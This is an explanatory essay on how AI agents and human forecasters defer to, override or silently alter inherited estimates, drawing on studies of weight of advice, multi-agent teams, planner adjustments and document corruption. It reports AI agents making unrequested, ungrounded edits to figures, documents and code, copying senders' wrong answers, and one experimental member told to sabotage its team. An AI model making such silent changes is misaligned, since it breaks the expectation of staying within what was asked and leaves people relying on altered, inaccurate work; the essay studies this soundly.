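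The best argument for Total Trust is that it still works when experts doubt themselves. Under an older principle called Reflection, the receiver adopts whatever opinions the expert turns out to have. But if the expert is only 70% sure that her opinions are the ones to defer to, a receiver who has just learned this for certain cannot consistently adopt her 70%. Total Trust avoids this problem because it doesn't require the receiver to match the expert exactly. The LessWrong forum post *local trust* gives the example of Alice, who is overconfident when she says 75%. You might correct her figure if you heard it, but you would still rather let her decide than decide without her.

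Total Trust is a demanding condition, however. It can fail in the bridge example even if the errors are independent and follow bell curves. The engineer is clearly the better estimator, but if the agent started from its own guess of 5.0 million and learned only that her estimate was at least 7.0 million, it should expect a cost of about 6.96 million, because very high estimates are often high partly by chance. That is slightly below the 7.0 million that Total Trust requires.

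The condition also depends on what the receiver expects, and the receiver may be wrong about the expert. It compares the expert's opinion only with the receiver's own, so it does not show whether a blend of the two would be better than either.

### A misplaced decimal point

Suppose the engineer's message gives the repair cost as 40 million but lists items that add up to 4.0 million, and the budgeting agent notices.

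On a strict reading of pre-emption, the agent should send 40 million, because her judgment replaces the other reasons, including the sum of the items. A defender can reply that the agent should defer to what the authority believes, and that the list is good evidence that she believes 4.0 million and mistyped it, so moving the decimal point back would be deferring to her. But this reply fails if she made the slip in her own spreadsheet and now believes the repair will cost 40 million. The defender would then need a limited version of the view whose exceptions include obvious slips.

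The total-evidence view easily covers this case, since checking a sum takes no knowledge of bridges. Lange's conditions apply a little less directly. A single slip is not a recurring error, but the agent can treat the sum as something the sender did not consider, since she probably would not have sent the message if she had compared the two numbers.

Total Trust fails here by a wide margin. The agent knows what such repairs cost and how easily people misplace decimal points, so if it learned only that the written figure was at least 30 million, it would expect a cost closer to 4 million. It can reject this figure and still use her estimates as a guide when they fall in the normal range.

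If the message contained only "40 million", without the list of items, the figure would still be suspicious, but the agent would no longer know what the engineer meant. She may have misplaced the decimal point, or she may now think the council must replace the whole bridge. So the agent should ask her or flag the figure, not change it.

### Noticing an error and using the figure anyway

All of this assumes that a receiver will act on an error it notices. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) found that language models often don't. The paper adapted a measure from psychology called the weight of advice. In the usual human experiment, a person makes an estimate, hears an adviser's estimate and gives a final answer. The weight of advice is how far the person moves toward the adviser's estimate, as a share of the distance between the two estimates. Someone who estimates 5.0 million,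 hears 4.0 million and then answers 4.2 million has given the advice a weight of 0.8.

Pradhan and Goley showed six models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source sometimes supported its claim with impossible statistics, such as a margin of error far too narrow for 2,400 customers. A weight of 0 meant the model's answer matched the average of the other sources, and a weight of 1 meant the answer matched this source's number. When this source stood alone against the other three, Claude Opus 4.5 gave it an average weight of 0.67 with impossible statistics and 0.68 with valid ones.

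When the six models reviewed the claim by itself, each identified the narrow margin as a flaw at least 95% of the time, although they did much worse on a subtler flaw in a marketing example. In one chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the margin suspicious and then proposed an estimate of 52–55%. The suspect source had claimed 49% and the others about 82%, so the model still gave the suspect source a weight of 0.8 to 0.9.

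Telling the models which statistical checks to run had mixed effects. With this checklist, Opus 4.5 reduced the weight it gave impossible statistics by 0.39 and the weight it gave valid ones by 0.18. Two smaller models gave both more weight. For Opus at least, the checklist was a useful filter, but it also made the model discount valid statistics considerably, and whoever wrote it had to know in advance what kind of error to look for.

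### Correct answers lost to a wrong message

The experiment by Gong and colleagues shows in detail how a sender's error displaces a correct answer. Receivers lost 297 of the 2,667 answers they could get right alone. The experiment covered five benchmarks: BIRD, in which models write database queries; HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and a version of MuSiQue, which ask questions that require facts from several passages; and DROP, which tests reading comprehension. The five receivers were GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5 and Qwen3.6-Plus. The main sender was GPT-4o mini, whose error rate ranged from 13% on 2WikiMultihopQA to 61% on BIRD.

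Each receiver had the passages or the database description it needed. The researchers counted a receiver as able to answer a question alone if it was right in at least two of three attempts without a message. They then compared the receiver's answers when the sender's message was hidden, when it was shown as written, and when it was rewritten to reach the opposite conclusion.

The highest loss rate was Kimi K2.6's on BIRD, where it lost 24 of 75 correct answers (32%). These rates include questions where the sender was right, so they understate the risk from a wrong message. Where the sender's answer could be checked, 90% of the losses followed a wrong answer from the sender.

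The receivers were mostly copying the senders. In 77 of the 82 lost answers the researchers examined (94%), the receiver gave the same wrong answer as the sender. If the messages had only confused the receivers, their errors would have varied more.

Reversing the messages confirmed that the conclusion mattered. These are GPT-4o mini's scores as a receiver on HotpotQA:

| | No message | Original message | Reversed message |
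|---|---|---|---|
| Sender was wrong | 57.4% | 37.0% | 66.7% |
| Sender was right | 90.8% | 96.0% | 57.0% |

The pattern was the same in all 11 pairings of receiver and benchmark that the researchers tested this way. In a stricter test, they took correct messages and changed only the final answer and at most one sentence stating the conclusion. On MuSiQue, GPT-4o mini then lost 12 of 48 correct answers, DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 13 of 51, and Kimi K2.6 lost 3 of 49. On BIRD, the three models together lost one of 113. A receiver may be less swayed by a bare conclusion when its own evidence is as structured as a database description.

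Asking the models to reason step by step did not reliably help either. In 60 cases where DeepSeek or Kimi reasoned at length and still repeated the sender's error, they nearly always cited the relevant evidence first. One question was whether Wayne Wang or W. D. Richter is the director from the United States. DeepSeek noted that Richter was born in Connecticut and that its teammate "oddly picks" Wang, then chose Wang "for consistency".

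### Extra information and the freedom to ignore it

According to a classic argument in decision theory, which Gong and colleagues trace to David Blackwell and Ronald Howard, extra information cannot hurt a decision-maker who is free to ignore it. The receiver can still do whatever it would have done without the message, so its best policy with the message must be at least as good, on average, as its best policy without it.

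The 297 lost answers do not refute this by themselves, because a receiver that sensibly follows a reliable sender will sometimes adopt its errors but may gain more correct answers than it loses. On DROP, GPT-4o mini lost five correct answers when it saw the messages, but its accuracy rose from 63.6% to 86.8%.

The average effect is a better test. Across the experiment, receivers that had the evidence scored 0.6 points lower with messages than without (95% confidence interval from 4.1 lower to 3.3 higher), so the messages brought them roughly no benefit. In some pairings, the messages clearly did harm. For example, GLM-5 answered 87 of the 150 BIRD questions correctly on its own, while the sender got only about 58 right. With the messages, GLM-5 gained 4 correct answers and lost 23.

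So one of the argument's assumptions must fail for GLM-5. The model may be unable to disregard a message once it has read it, or it may overestimate how reliable the sender is. The argument guarantees a gain only according to the receiver's own probabilities, and nobody had told the receivers how often the sender was wrong. Both explanations are probably partly true. An explicit instruction that the evidence took precedence over the message made no detectable difference, which is hard to explain only by ignorance of the sender's error rate.

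If the receiver cannot ignore bad messages, the system could try to remove them first. Let *g* be the accuracy gained by removing a wrong message and *l* the accuracy lost by removing a right one. If a share *q* of the removed messages really are wrong, removal helps when *qg* is larger than (1 − *q*)*l*, which means

*q* > *l* / (*g* + *l*).

On BIRD, removing a wrong message raised the score by 10.9 points on average and removing a right one lowered it by 20.7, so removal improves the score overall only if at least 66% of the removed messages are wrong. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the gain was only 1.7 points and the loss was 25.4, so at least 94% must be wrong.

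Gong and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to detect wrong messages. On BIRD, 92% of the messages it flagged were wrong, and removing the flagged messages raised accuracy from 40.0% to 46.0%. On 2WikiMultihopQA, only 35% of the flagged messages were wrong, and removing them lowered accuracy from 74.2% to 73.0%. Wrong messages were harder to detect there because the sender made few mistakes. The changes in accuracy are small for samples of 150 and 120 questions, but both are in the direction the formula predicts.

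Removing a whole message can also discard useful work. When Kimi K2.6 was the sender on MuSiQue, its wrong messages lowered the receiver's score by 22.8 points on questions the receiver could answer alone, but raised it by 19.1 points on the others. In most cases where a wrong message helped, the right answer appeared somewhere in Kimi's reasoning. A more selective remedy is to tell the receiver exactly where the message conflicts with the evidence. This warning helped more than the others tested, but someone must already have found the error.

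### Disagreement counts for too much

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then showed them an invented answer attributed to another language model, along with that model's stated accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. They measured the receiving model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two options, so they could compare its change of mind with the change that Bayes' rule prescribes.

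For example, suppose the receiver is 75% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

(0.75 × 0.30) / (0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.70) = 56%,

so it should keep its answer. In general, it should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model, switched far too readily when it could not see its first answer:

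| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Confidence below which it should switch | Confidence below which it usually switched |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

In the first row, the adviser is no better than a coin toss, so its answer carries no information. Across all levels of accuracy, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule prescribes and supporting advice moved it 1.1 times as far, a difference that ignorance of the adviser's accuracy cannot explain.

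In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, opposing advice made Gemma switch its answer 39.2% of the time when its first answer stayed visible, compared with 85.0% when that answer was hidden. But Gong and colleagues found that letting the receiver answer before it saw the message gave no protection against wrong messages. Their sender gave reasons as well as an answer, while Kumaran and colleagues' adviser gave only an answer. Gong and colleagues' prompt for the second step also has no place for the receiver's first answer, so writing an answer down may protect it only if the model can still see it later.

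Even then, the protection does not depend on whether the answer is right. Seeing its own answer raised Gemma's confidence by about 21 percentage points without giving it any new information. A budgeting agent that can see its draft of 5.0 million may therefore be too reluctant to change that figure, while the same agent without the draft may change its estimate at the first objection. GPT-4o showed both biases, and o1-preview also stuck to answers it could see. These models are old, so current ones may behave differently.

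*Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) reviews studies in which people, too, can systematically give advice too much or too little weight, although they give more weight to advisers who seem expert. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, participants often agreed with a unanimous group that was plainly wrong about the length of a line.

### Whether it matters who sent the message

Bajaj and Tiganj's own experiments suggest that models also respond to expertise. They gave four models yes-or-no questions, each with a sentence such as "I asked 9 domain experts" and the answer the group had supposedly given. Other versions attributed the answer to friends or to other language models. The answer was right half of the time, whichever group it was attributed to.

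When nine experts gave a wrong answer to a reading question, the models agreed with them 36.5% of the time, compared with 16.0% when the answer came from nine language models. On moral questions the figures were 63.9% and 38.7%. Friends had about the same influence as language models. When one expert and one language model disagreed, the models seldom changed their answer, but on the reading questions 91% of their changes were towards the expert.

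Gong and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They gave receivers the same wrong messages from HotpotQA under different labels and counted the correct answers that each receiver lost:

| How the prompt described the message | GPT-4o mini (of 64) | DeepSeek-V3.2 (of 64) | Kimi K2.6 (of 70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message shown | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A teammate's draft | 17 | 10 | 3 |
| An unverified tool's draft | 16 | 8 | 3 |
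| No source named | 18 | 10 | 6 |
| A teammate's draft, with evidence taking precedence | 16 | 7 | 4 |

None of the differences between the labels is statistically significant, but Kimi lost too few answers for a precise comparison. It had lost 19 in the main HotpotQA experiment, which used different prompts, so the size of the effect depends on the set-up.

The two sets of results are compatible. Gong and colleagues never described the sender as an expert, and Bajaj and Tiganj also found no reliable difference between friends and language models, neither of which is especially expert. Bajaj and Tiganj's messages contained no reasoning, so the label was the only clue to how good an answer was. Gong and colleagues' receivers had an argument to read, which may have influenced them more than its source did. Neither study tested a reasoned message with an expert's name on it, which is what the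 budgeting agent gets from the engineer.

Bajaj and Tiganj's results do not show that models prefer humans as such. The study included human experts and ordinary language models but no language model described as an expert, so it cannot separate the effect of being human from the effect of being an expert. When the human was only a friend, most of the changes went towards the language model.

Giving experts more weight is reasonable if they usually know more. But an expert label is easy to write, and in this experiment it had no connection with accuracy. A designer who wants the budgeting agent to rely on the engineer for good reason could give it her record of accuracy on similar bridges, though Kumaran and colleagues' results suggest that a model may still misuse that record.

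### Teams that average their expert away

In group discussions, models can make the opposite mistake of giving an expert too little weight. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four models discuss a problem for four rounds. In one task, taken from research on human teams, the teams ranked 15 items by how useful each would be after a crash landing on the Moon. One member of each team received NASA's reasoning about every item. The teams consisted of Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini or both.

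The teams' rankings had 79% more error than the expert's own ranking. When the researchers told the teams who the expert was and urged them to defer, the figure was 82%. On a similar task about survival at sea, it was 56% without this information and 59% with it. So identifying the expert was not the teams' main problem. Pappu and colleagues cite earlier research finding that human teams reliably match their best member once they know who it is.

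Pappu and colleagues use Raz's and Zagzebski's distinction to explain the failure. They classified team members' behavior in the discussions and found that teams did worse when non-experts proposed compromises (a correlation of 0.55 with the shortfall on the Moon task) and better when non-experts yielded (−0.44). In one discussion, the expert explained why a heating unit should not move up the list, and another member proposed eighth place as a compromise. These correlations don't prove that compromise caused the errors.

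The result supports deference in this task but is only a weak argument against the total-evidence view. The other three members had no special information, so a careful weighing of the evidence would also have given their opinions almost no weight. The teams came closer to splitting the difference. In another version of the experiment, each member held part of the relevant information, so deferring to any one member would have lost most of it. On a task about choosing a student president, telling these teams who knew what reduced their excess error from 66% to 17%, though with considerable uncertainty.

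On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the study reports that the teams fell 41.1% short of 47.5%, the score of a hypothetical team that always picks a member with the right answer if there is one. The real teams scored 28%, about the same as their best single model, which scored 29%. When the researchers told the teams which member was strongest on each question, they reached 36%. With that help, the teams beat their best single model on four of the five benchmarks. The single model had no such help, so the comparison favors the teams, but it does show that they could make some use of an expert.

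Compromise also limits the damage a bad member can do, because the team gives every member a similar weight. When Pappu and colleagues told one member to sabotage the team with the worst possible ranking, the team's performance barely fell. Similar weights also limit how much an expert can help.

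## Changes without grounds, and what human forecasters show about them

A receiver that gives an expert too much or too little weight is still weighing evidence, but a receiver can also change a figure without any evidence. Suppose the budgeting agent reads the engineer's report, finds no fault in it, and knows nothing she didn't know. If it still sends 4.1 million because her 4.0 million looked a little low, it has made an ownership edit.

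More exactly, a change to an inherited estimate is an ownership edit if it meets three conditions:

1. The receiver puts forward a different value for the same quantity.
2. Nobody asked for the change.
3. At the time, the receiver has no information that the sender lacked, and has identified no error in the sender's work, that would support the change.

The third condition can apply to part of a change. If steel prices have risen since the inspection, adding 0.1 million to the cost, an agent that raises the estimate by 0.6 million has grounds for 0.1 million of the increase, and the other 0.5 million is an ownership edit.

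The definition of an ownership edit leaves out motive because an observer can't see it, although the name suggests one. *Do 'big losses' in judgmental adjustments to statistical forecasts affect experts' behaviour?* (Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin, 2016) lists four reasons why people adjust computer forecasts: they know of a coming event, they want to match a budget or a political target, they mistake noise for a pattern, or they want "a sense of ownership". An agent that changes an estimate because it mistakes noise for a pattern also makes an ownership edit.

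### Changes that look similar

A warranted revision can turn out wrong. Suppose steel prices jump and the agent raises the estimate to 4.3 million, not knowing that the contractor bought the steel in advance, and the repair costs 4.0 million after all. The revision made the estimate less accurate, but the agent had good grounds for it at the time. Likewise, an ownership edit is still unwarranted if the cost happens to land near the new figure.

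If the agent types 4.9 million when it meant to forward 4.0 million, it has made a copying error rather than a deliberate revision, and it would presumably restore the original if someone showed it both figures. Sometimes the rest of the document shows which kind of change occurred, for example when the budget total still includes 4.0 million. Without such a clue, a single changed number may be impossible to classify.

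Writing 4.0 million as 4,000 thousand doesn't change the value. Rounding changes it slightly, but a rounding rule that the agent applies to every figure in the budget isn't a judgment about the bridge. Such a rule can still mislead readers. If the engineer had written 4.24 million, rounding to one decimal place would make the repair appear to fit the council's limit of 4.2 million.

An agent may also change an estimate because of social pressure. Suppose a finance officer tells the agent three times that 4.0 million is too high, without giving a reason, and the agent lowers the figure. This isn't an ownership edit, because somebody asked for the change, but it may be just as groundless. The officer's insistence is evidence about the cost only to the extent that the officer knows about bridges. The two kinds of change are worth distinguishing because they need different remedies. Telling an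 agent to leave figures alone won't help much if someone else keeps pushing it to change them. Such pressure is common in companies. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) cites an earlier study of a multinational in which 92% of forecasters thought that organizational politics influenced their forecasts.

A safety margin is the easiest of these to mistake for an ownership edit. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) describes a British retailer whose planners were often estimating how much stock to hold when they raised the computer's sales forecasts. If the computer predicted sales of 500 units, they might enter 550 so that the shops would rarely run out. They seemed to be ruining the forecasts, because the average error went from 32% of actual sales to 65% when they raised one.

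Such a figure can be right for its purpose. If each unit short costs *u* and each unit left over costs *v*, the cheapest stock level is the one that demand exceeds with probability *v* / (*u* + *v*). If a unit short costs nine times as much as a unit left over, that probability is one in ten. If the forecast errors also follow a bell curve with a typical size of 39 units, the cheapest level is 550.

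The planners were therefore estimating a different quantity, which fails the first condition. But they called the result a forecast, so a manager could easily have read 550 as expected sales. They had also never decided how much risk of running out to accept, so nobody could check whether the margin was the right size.

### A hunch, and a request to improve the figure

Suppose the budgeting agent has handled thousands of bridge reports and something about this one makes 4.0 million seem low, but the agent can't say what. If the hunch is sound, it reflects information that the engineer lacked, so acting on it isn't an ownership edit. Whether a change is an ownership edit depends on what the change is based on, and an agent may not be able to put that into words.

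Other people can't tell a sound hunch from a baseless one just by looking at it, and the agent may not be able to either. But anyone can check a record of the agent's earlier hunches to see whether they usually pointed towards the true cost. The record also indicates how large a change is reasonable, and it can justify blending in part of the agent's own guess. Without a record, the agent should flag its doubt and leave the figure at 4.0 million.

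In the other hard case, somebody asks the agent to "improve" the estimate. "Improve" normally means "make more accurate", so the person has asked the agent to look for grounds and to change the estimate only if it finds some. If it finds none, it should return 4.0 million and say that it found none. Sending 4.1 million to show that it did something would still be an ownership edit, because nobody asked for a change without grounds. If the person instead asks for the agent's own estimate, the agent can answer 5.0 million, as long as it labels the figure as its own.

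### What planners do to computer forecasts

The best long-run evidence on changes to inherited estimates comes from human planners who adjust their companies' computer sales forecasts, often in meetings with marketing and sales staff. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four such companies. Three were manufacturers, of drugs, food and household products, and the fourth was the retailer with the safety margins.

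Adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the four companies. Larger adjustments tended to improve it more, while small ones often made forecasts less accurate. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and were more often in the wrong direction.

The sample is less large than it sounds. According to the team's 2006 working paper, the manufacturers' planners changed between 61% and 92% of their forecasts, but the retailer supplied most of the data and changed few of its forecasts. The findings about adjustments therefore rest on fewer than 13,000 changes. The working paper gives these results for the manufacturers, with errors as percentages of actual sales:

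| | Upward changes | Downward changes |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, smaller half of changes | 55% | 63% |
| Right direction, larger half of changes | 74% | 79% |
| Median error, before and after | 20.2% → 17.6% | 20.7% → 15.7% |
| Average error, before and after | 29.1% → 39.6% | 46.9% → 26.6% |

The small upward changes were in the right direction 55% of the time, only slightly better than a coin toss, so they contained very little information. The small downward changes did somewhat better. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that people make large changes only when they have a good reason, because a large mistake attracts attention from senior managers, and that small changes are often tweaks or hedges.

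For upward changes, the median error fell slightly while the average rose by a third, so a minority of very bad changes must have outweighed many modest improvements. Percentage errors also exaggerate the harm, because they can't exceed 100% of sales when a forecast is too low but have no limit when it is too high.

Petropoulos and colleagues propose a useful way to score a single change:

β = (new figure − inherited figure) / (outcome − inherited figure).

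A negative β means the change went in the wrong direction. A β of 1 is a perfect correction, and any β between 0 and 2 makes the estimate more accurate. If the bridge costs 4.3 million, a revision from 4.0 to 4.2 million has a β of 0.67, and one from 4.0 to 4.6 million has a β of 2, which leaves the error as large as before.

Of the manufacturers' upward changes, 34% went in the wrong direction, 32% went in the right direction but were too large, and the rest were too small. These forecasts were typically 9.8% too low before the changes and 9.4% too high afterwards. So as a group the planners had grounds for raising the forecasts, but not by as much as they did.

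How many of the changes were ownership edits? The data can't show this, because it would require knowing what each planner knew. In Fildes and Goodwin's survey, 69% of companies claimed to record the reason for each adjustment, but none of the four companies that the researchers observed did so effectively. Franses and Legerstee, in *What drives the quality of expert SKU-level sales forecasts*, also note that such records hardly exist, so researchers have to infer what experts do from the figures. ("SKU" stands for stock-keeping unit, a single product line.)

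Laboratory experiments fill part of this gap because the experimenters control what the participants know. The working paper reviews several in which people adjusted statistical forecasts although they had no extra information. In one, by Lim and O'Connor (1995), participants kept adjusting even though a display showed them that their changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money.

### Later studies of planners

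Fildes and Goodwin (2021), in *Stability in the inefficient use of forecasting systems*, followed one drug company over fifteen years. The company was one of the original four, so the study isn't independent evidence, but it describes the process in much more detail. The planners first prepared a baseline forecast from past sales, officially without using any news about the market, and then adjusted it for such news in review meetings.

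In the first step, planners often overrode the software by choosing how much sales history it would use, or by dragging the trend line with a mouse until it "looked right". This comes close to a pure case of ownership editing, since the baseline was officially meant only to extend past sales, though planners did bring in some knowledge of the market. The median error of the resulting baselines was 14.5%, against 14.8% for automatic forecasts, so the planners' changes made almost no difference to accuracy. The company had not kept its original automatic forecasts, so the researchers recreated them with similar software.

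In the second step, people at the meetings changed 62% of the baselines. The median error fell from 17.3% to 14.3%, but only 51% of the changed forecasts became more accurate. The gains again came from downward changes. On a measure that compares absolute errors directly, which avoids the problem with percentages, downward changes reduced the error by 20% and upward changes increased it by 11%.

Managers called the final figures "System forecasts", although people had often changed them twice. In the terms used for AI agents, these changes were silent revisions. Anyone who used the final figures to judge the software was also judging the planners.

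Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, reanalyzed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy for just over half of the products. Upward changes were again more likely to reduce accuracy, while downward changes, especially large ones, usually improved it. The researchers found only weak evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked. Planners seemed instead to respond to irrelevant or uninformative cues. Of all these results, this one bears most directly on ownership edits, though the researchers still inferred the planners' reasons from the numbers.

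Results from the drug industry are less favorable to planners. *Do experts' adjustments on model-based SKU-level forecasts improve forecast quality?* (2010) covers experts in 35 countries and concludes that their forecasts were at best as good as the computer's and more often worse, because the experts gave too much weight to their own contribution. *Properties of expert adjustments of model-based SKU-level forecasts* (2009) found that the adjustments were largely predictable, and that an expert's earlier adjustments counted about three times as much as the model's past errors in predicting them. Adjustments based on genuine news should be hard to predict from the previous month's adjustments, so these look more like habit.

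But the experts' views had some value. Franses and Legerstee (2011), in *Experts' adjustment to model-based SKU-level forecasts*, found that giving the experts' adjustments less weight made the adjusted forecasts more accurate. Their *Combining SKU-level sales forecasts from models and experts* (2009) found that a blend of the model's and the expert's forecasts was usually the most accurate. The experts who got the most weight in the blend were more experienced and departed only modestly from the model's forecast.

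That last result qualifies the advice to avoid small changes. An expert who usually stays close to the computer's forecast may be adding something useful, even if many of the small changes are tweaks without grounds, so the size of a change is at best a rough clue to whether it has grounds.

### Central bankers and their staff

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets US interest rates. Its members publish their economic forecasts after seeing those of the Federal Reserve's professional staff, so they can keep an expert estimate or revise it. In *The FOMC versus the Staff* (2008), Christina and David Romer found that the best combination of the two sets of forecasts gives almost all the weight to the staff's for inflation and unemployment. The results for economic growth were less clear.

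If the committee's disagreements with the staff added so little information, its members were changing good forecasts without improving them. The Romers also found signs that the committee acted on these differences when it set interest rates. In an interview with the Minneapolis Fed, Christina Romer called the work a "first pass" and noted that the data were limited.

Martin Ellison and Thomas Sargent replied in *A Defense of the FOMC* (2012) that the comparison rests on a misunderstanding of the committee's figures. A policymaker who doesn't fully trust a model may want a policy that works tolerably well even if the model is wrong in a harmful way. To design one, the policymaker works out what would happen in a plausible worst case. Ellison and Sargent argue that the committee's figures describe this worst case rather than what its members expected, and that this explains the Romers' results.

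If this defense is right, the committee was in the same position as the retailer. The committee and the staff were answering different questions, so the committee's figures weren't ownership edits, but people who read them as ordinary forecasts would have been misled. The defense shows how a sensible committee could have produced such figures, but it isn't direct evidence that the members reasoned this way.

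The Romers' result also hasn't held up in later data. Binder and Wetzel (2018), in *The FOMC versus the staff, revisited*, found that policymakers had improved on the staff's forecasts in more recent years, especially when economic conditions were bad or uncertain. Perhaps experienced people notice things in unusual times that the staff's methods miss. The finding shows that policymakers don't always make the forecast worse, but it doesn't settle the argument with Ellison and Sargent, because worst-case figures would also look accurate in bad times.

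### Why people do it

The explanation with the best experimental support is that people see patterns in noise. Outside the laboratory, Fildes and Goodwin observed review meetings in which managers looked for a cause behind every recent movement in a sales graph. One manager said that sales were always better in November, then added that they hadn't been the year before. Managers who believe they have found a cause think they have grounds for a change, so asking planners for a reason won't stop these changes unless somebody checks the reason.

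Optimism would explain why upward changes do worse, particularly when sales staff are enthusiastic about a promotion. Incentives would also explain it, because a department that is blamed for empty shelves has reason to raise forecasts whether or not anyone in it is optimistic. The sales data fit both explanations.

Evidence that people want to control a forecast comes mainly from research on *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is more accurate than the person. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described this in 2015. In a 2018 paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, they let some participants modify an algorithm's forecasts. These participants were much more willing to use the algorithm, even when they could make only small changes, and their forecasts were more accurate as a result. Allowing larger changes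 made little difference to their willingness, which suggests that they wanted some control but not necessarily a lot.

This is good evidence that people value being able to adjust a forecast. It is also a practical reason to tolerate some ownership edits, since a slightly worse version of a good forecast is better than one that people refuse to use. But the experiments don't show that a wish for control drives professional planners' adjustments. Fildes and Goodwin also suggest an *illusion of control*, in which the effort of adjusting a forecast makes planners feel they can influence or predict demand. They draw this from general psychology and did not measure it in the companies.

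The wish to be seen contributing best fits the idea of an ownership edit, but it has the weakest support. Fildes and Goodwin write that some planners seemed to be leaving a "calling card" on the forecasts. They also repeat a consultant's remark that meetings change more of the forecasts discussed early, as if people later felt they had done enough to justify the meeting. That is an anecdote, and tiredness would also explain it. In the drug company, product managers could gain prestige by showing their market knowledge at meetings. The researchers' interviews and observations make this motive plausible, but a study of one company can't separate it from the other causes.

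These causes may not operate in AI systems. A language model has no job to justify or colleagues to impress, and research on planners can't show whether anything in a model works like a wish for control. Models learn from human writing and often from human ratings, so they might reproduce the habit without the motive. They might also change figures for reasons that no planner has, such as a prompt that tells every agent in the chain to refine what it receives. Only experiments on AI agents can show whether they make ownership edits and what causes them to do so.

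## Unneeded changes by AI agents

When an AI agent changes something that nobody asked it to change, it may be making an ownership edit, which is a change with no new information or identified error behind it. It may also have copied the material badly, guessed at something it didn't know, or given in to a complaint. These causes call for different remedies. In four experiments that researchers ran in 2026, agents altered things they should have left alone. The researchers weren't looking for ownership edits, but their results give some evidence about the causes.

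### Documents that lose content as agents edit them

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tests how well language models preserve a document while they work on it. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each of the 310 work environments contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), five to ten editing tasks, and related files that the tasks don't require.

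Normally, someone has to write out the correct result of an edit before it can be scored. Laban and colleagues avoided this by pairing each task with its reverse. In one pair, a model splits a non-profit's ledger into separate files by type of expense. Then, in a new session, it merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original ledger.

For each domain, a program compares the content of the two versions. In recipes, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. A model can lose many points for changing 200 g of butter to 800 g, but it loses none for rewriting 200 g as 0.2 kg.

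Each run consisted of ten such round trips, or 20 edits. These are the average scores of the three strongest of the 19 models, and of an older one:

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

The three strongest models corrupted about 25% of the content on average, and the average across all 19 models was about 50%. Python code was the main exception, with 17 of the 19 models scoring at least 98% after 20 edits. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in only 11 of the 52 domains.

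About 80% of the damage came from a few round trips that each lowered the score by at least 10 points, although the averages suggest a steady decline. GPT-5.4 had at least one such drop in 55% of its runs, but only 14% of its runs had one by the end of the first round trip. Someone who checked only the early edits would therefore usually have found nothing seriously wrong.

Weaker models mostly deleted content, while frontier models mostly altered it. Alterations are probably harder to notice. If the bridge disappeared from the town council's budget, a councillor might ask where it had gone, but 4.9 million in place of 4.0 million would look plausible.

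Most of these changes look like copying errors, because the damage grew with the amount of text the model had to handle. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on documents of 10,000. Removing the irrelevant files raised its score in the main experiment from 71.5% to 77.8%. An agent that changed figures because it disagreed with them would presumably do so in short documents too, whether or not irrelevant files were present.

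Some of the damage may also come from guessing. The second session starts with only the first one's output, so if the first session dropped a detail, the model has to invent it or leave it out. The scores show only that content changed, so some of the errors could also be ownership edits.

When Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models tools for editing files and running code, the models' final scores fell by about 6 points on average. An agent that can search and replace doesn't have to retype a whole document, but all four models still wrote out files themselves more often than they edited them with code. The researchers note that their tool set-up was basic.

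Microsoft, where the three researchers work, later published a clarification titled *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test, not a measure of overall capability, task success or user outcomes. It adds that production systems can limit the damage with verification loops and specialized tools. That is plausible, but the note gives no figures for how much they help.

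As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a rerun on newer models. Newer models would probably do better, since GPT-5.4 came out only 16 months after the version of GPT-4o in the table. The 25% figure is best read as applying to the frontier models of early 2026 when they work through long chains of unchecked edits.

### Repairs that rewrite working code

An agent fixing one fault in a piece of work may also change parts that had no fault. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, measured this in computer code, where every unnecessary change gives human reviewers more to check. They planted one or two small bugs in the correct solution to each of 400 Python problems, so they knew the smallest possible fix for each. Half of these fixes change a single token, and none changes more than two lines.

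Let *C* be the code with the bug, *G* the smallest fix and *M* the model's repair. Write *d* for the share of tokens that differ between two versions. The excess is then

*d*(*M*, *C*) − *d*(*G*, *C*).

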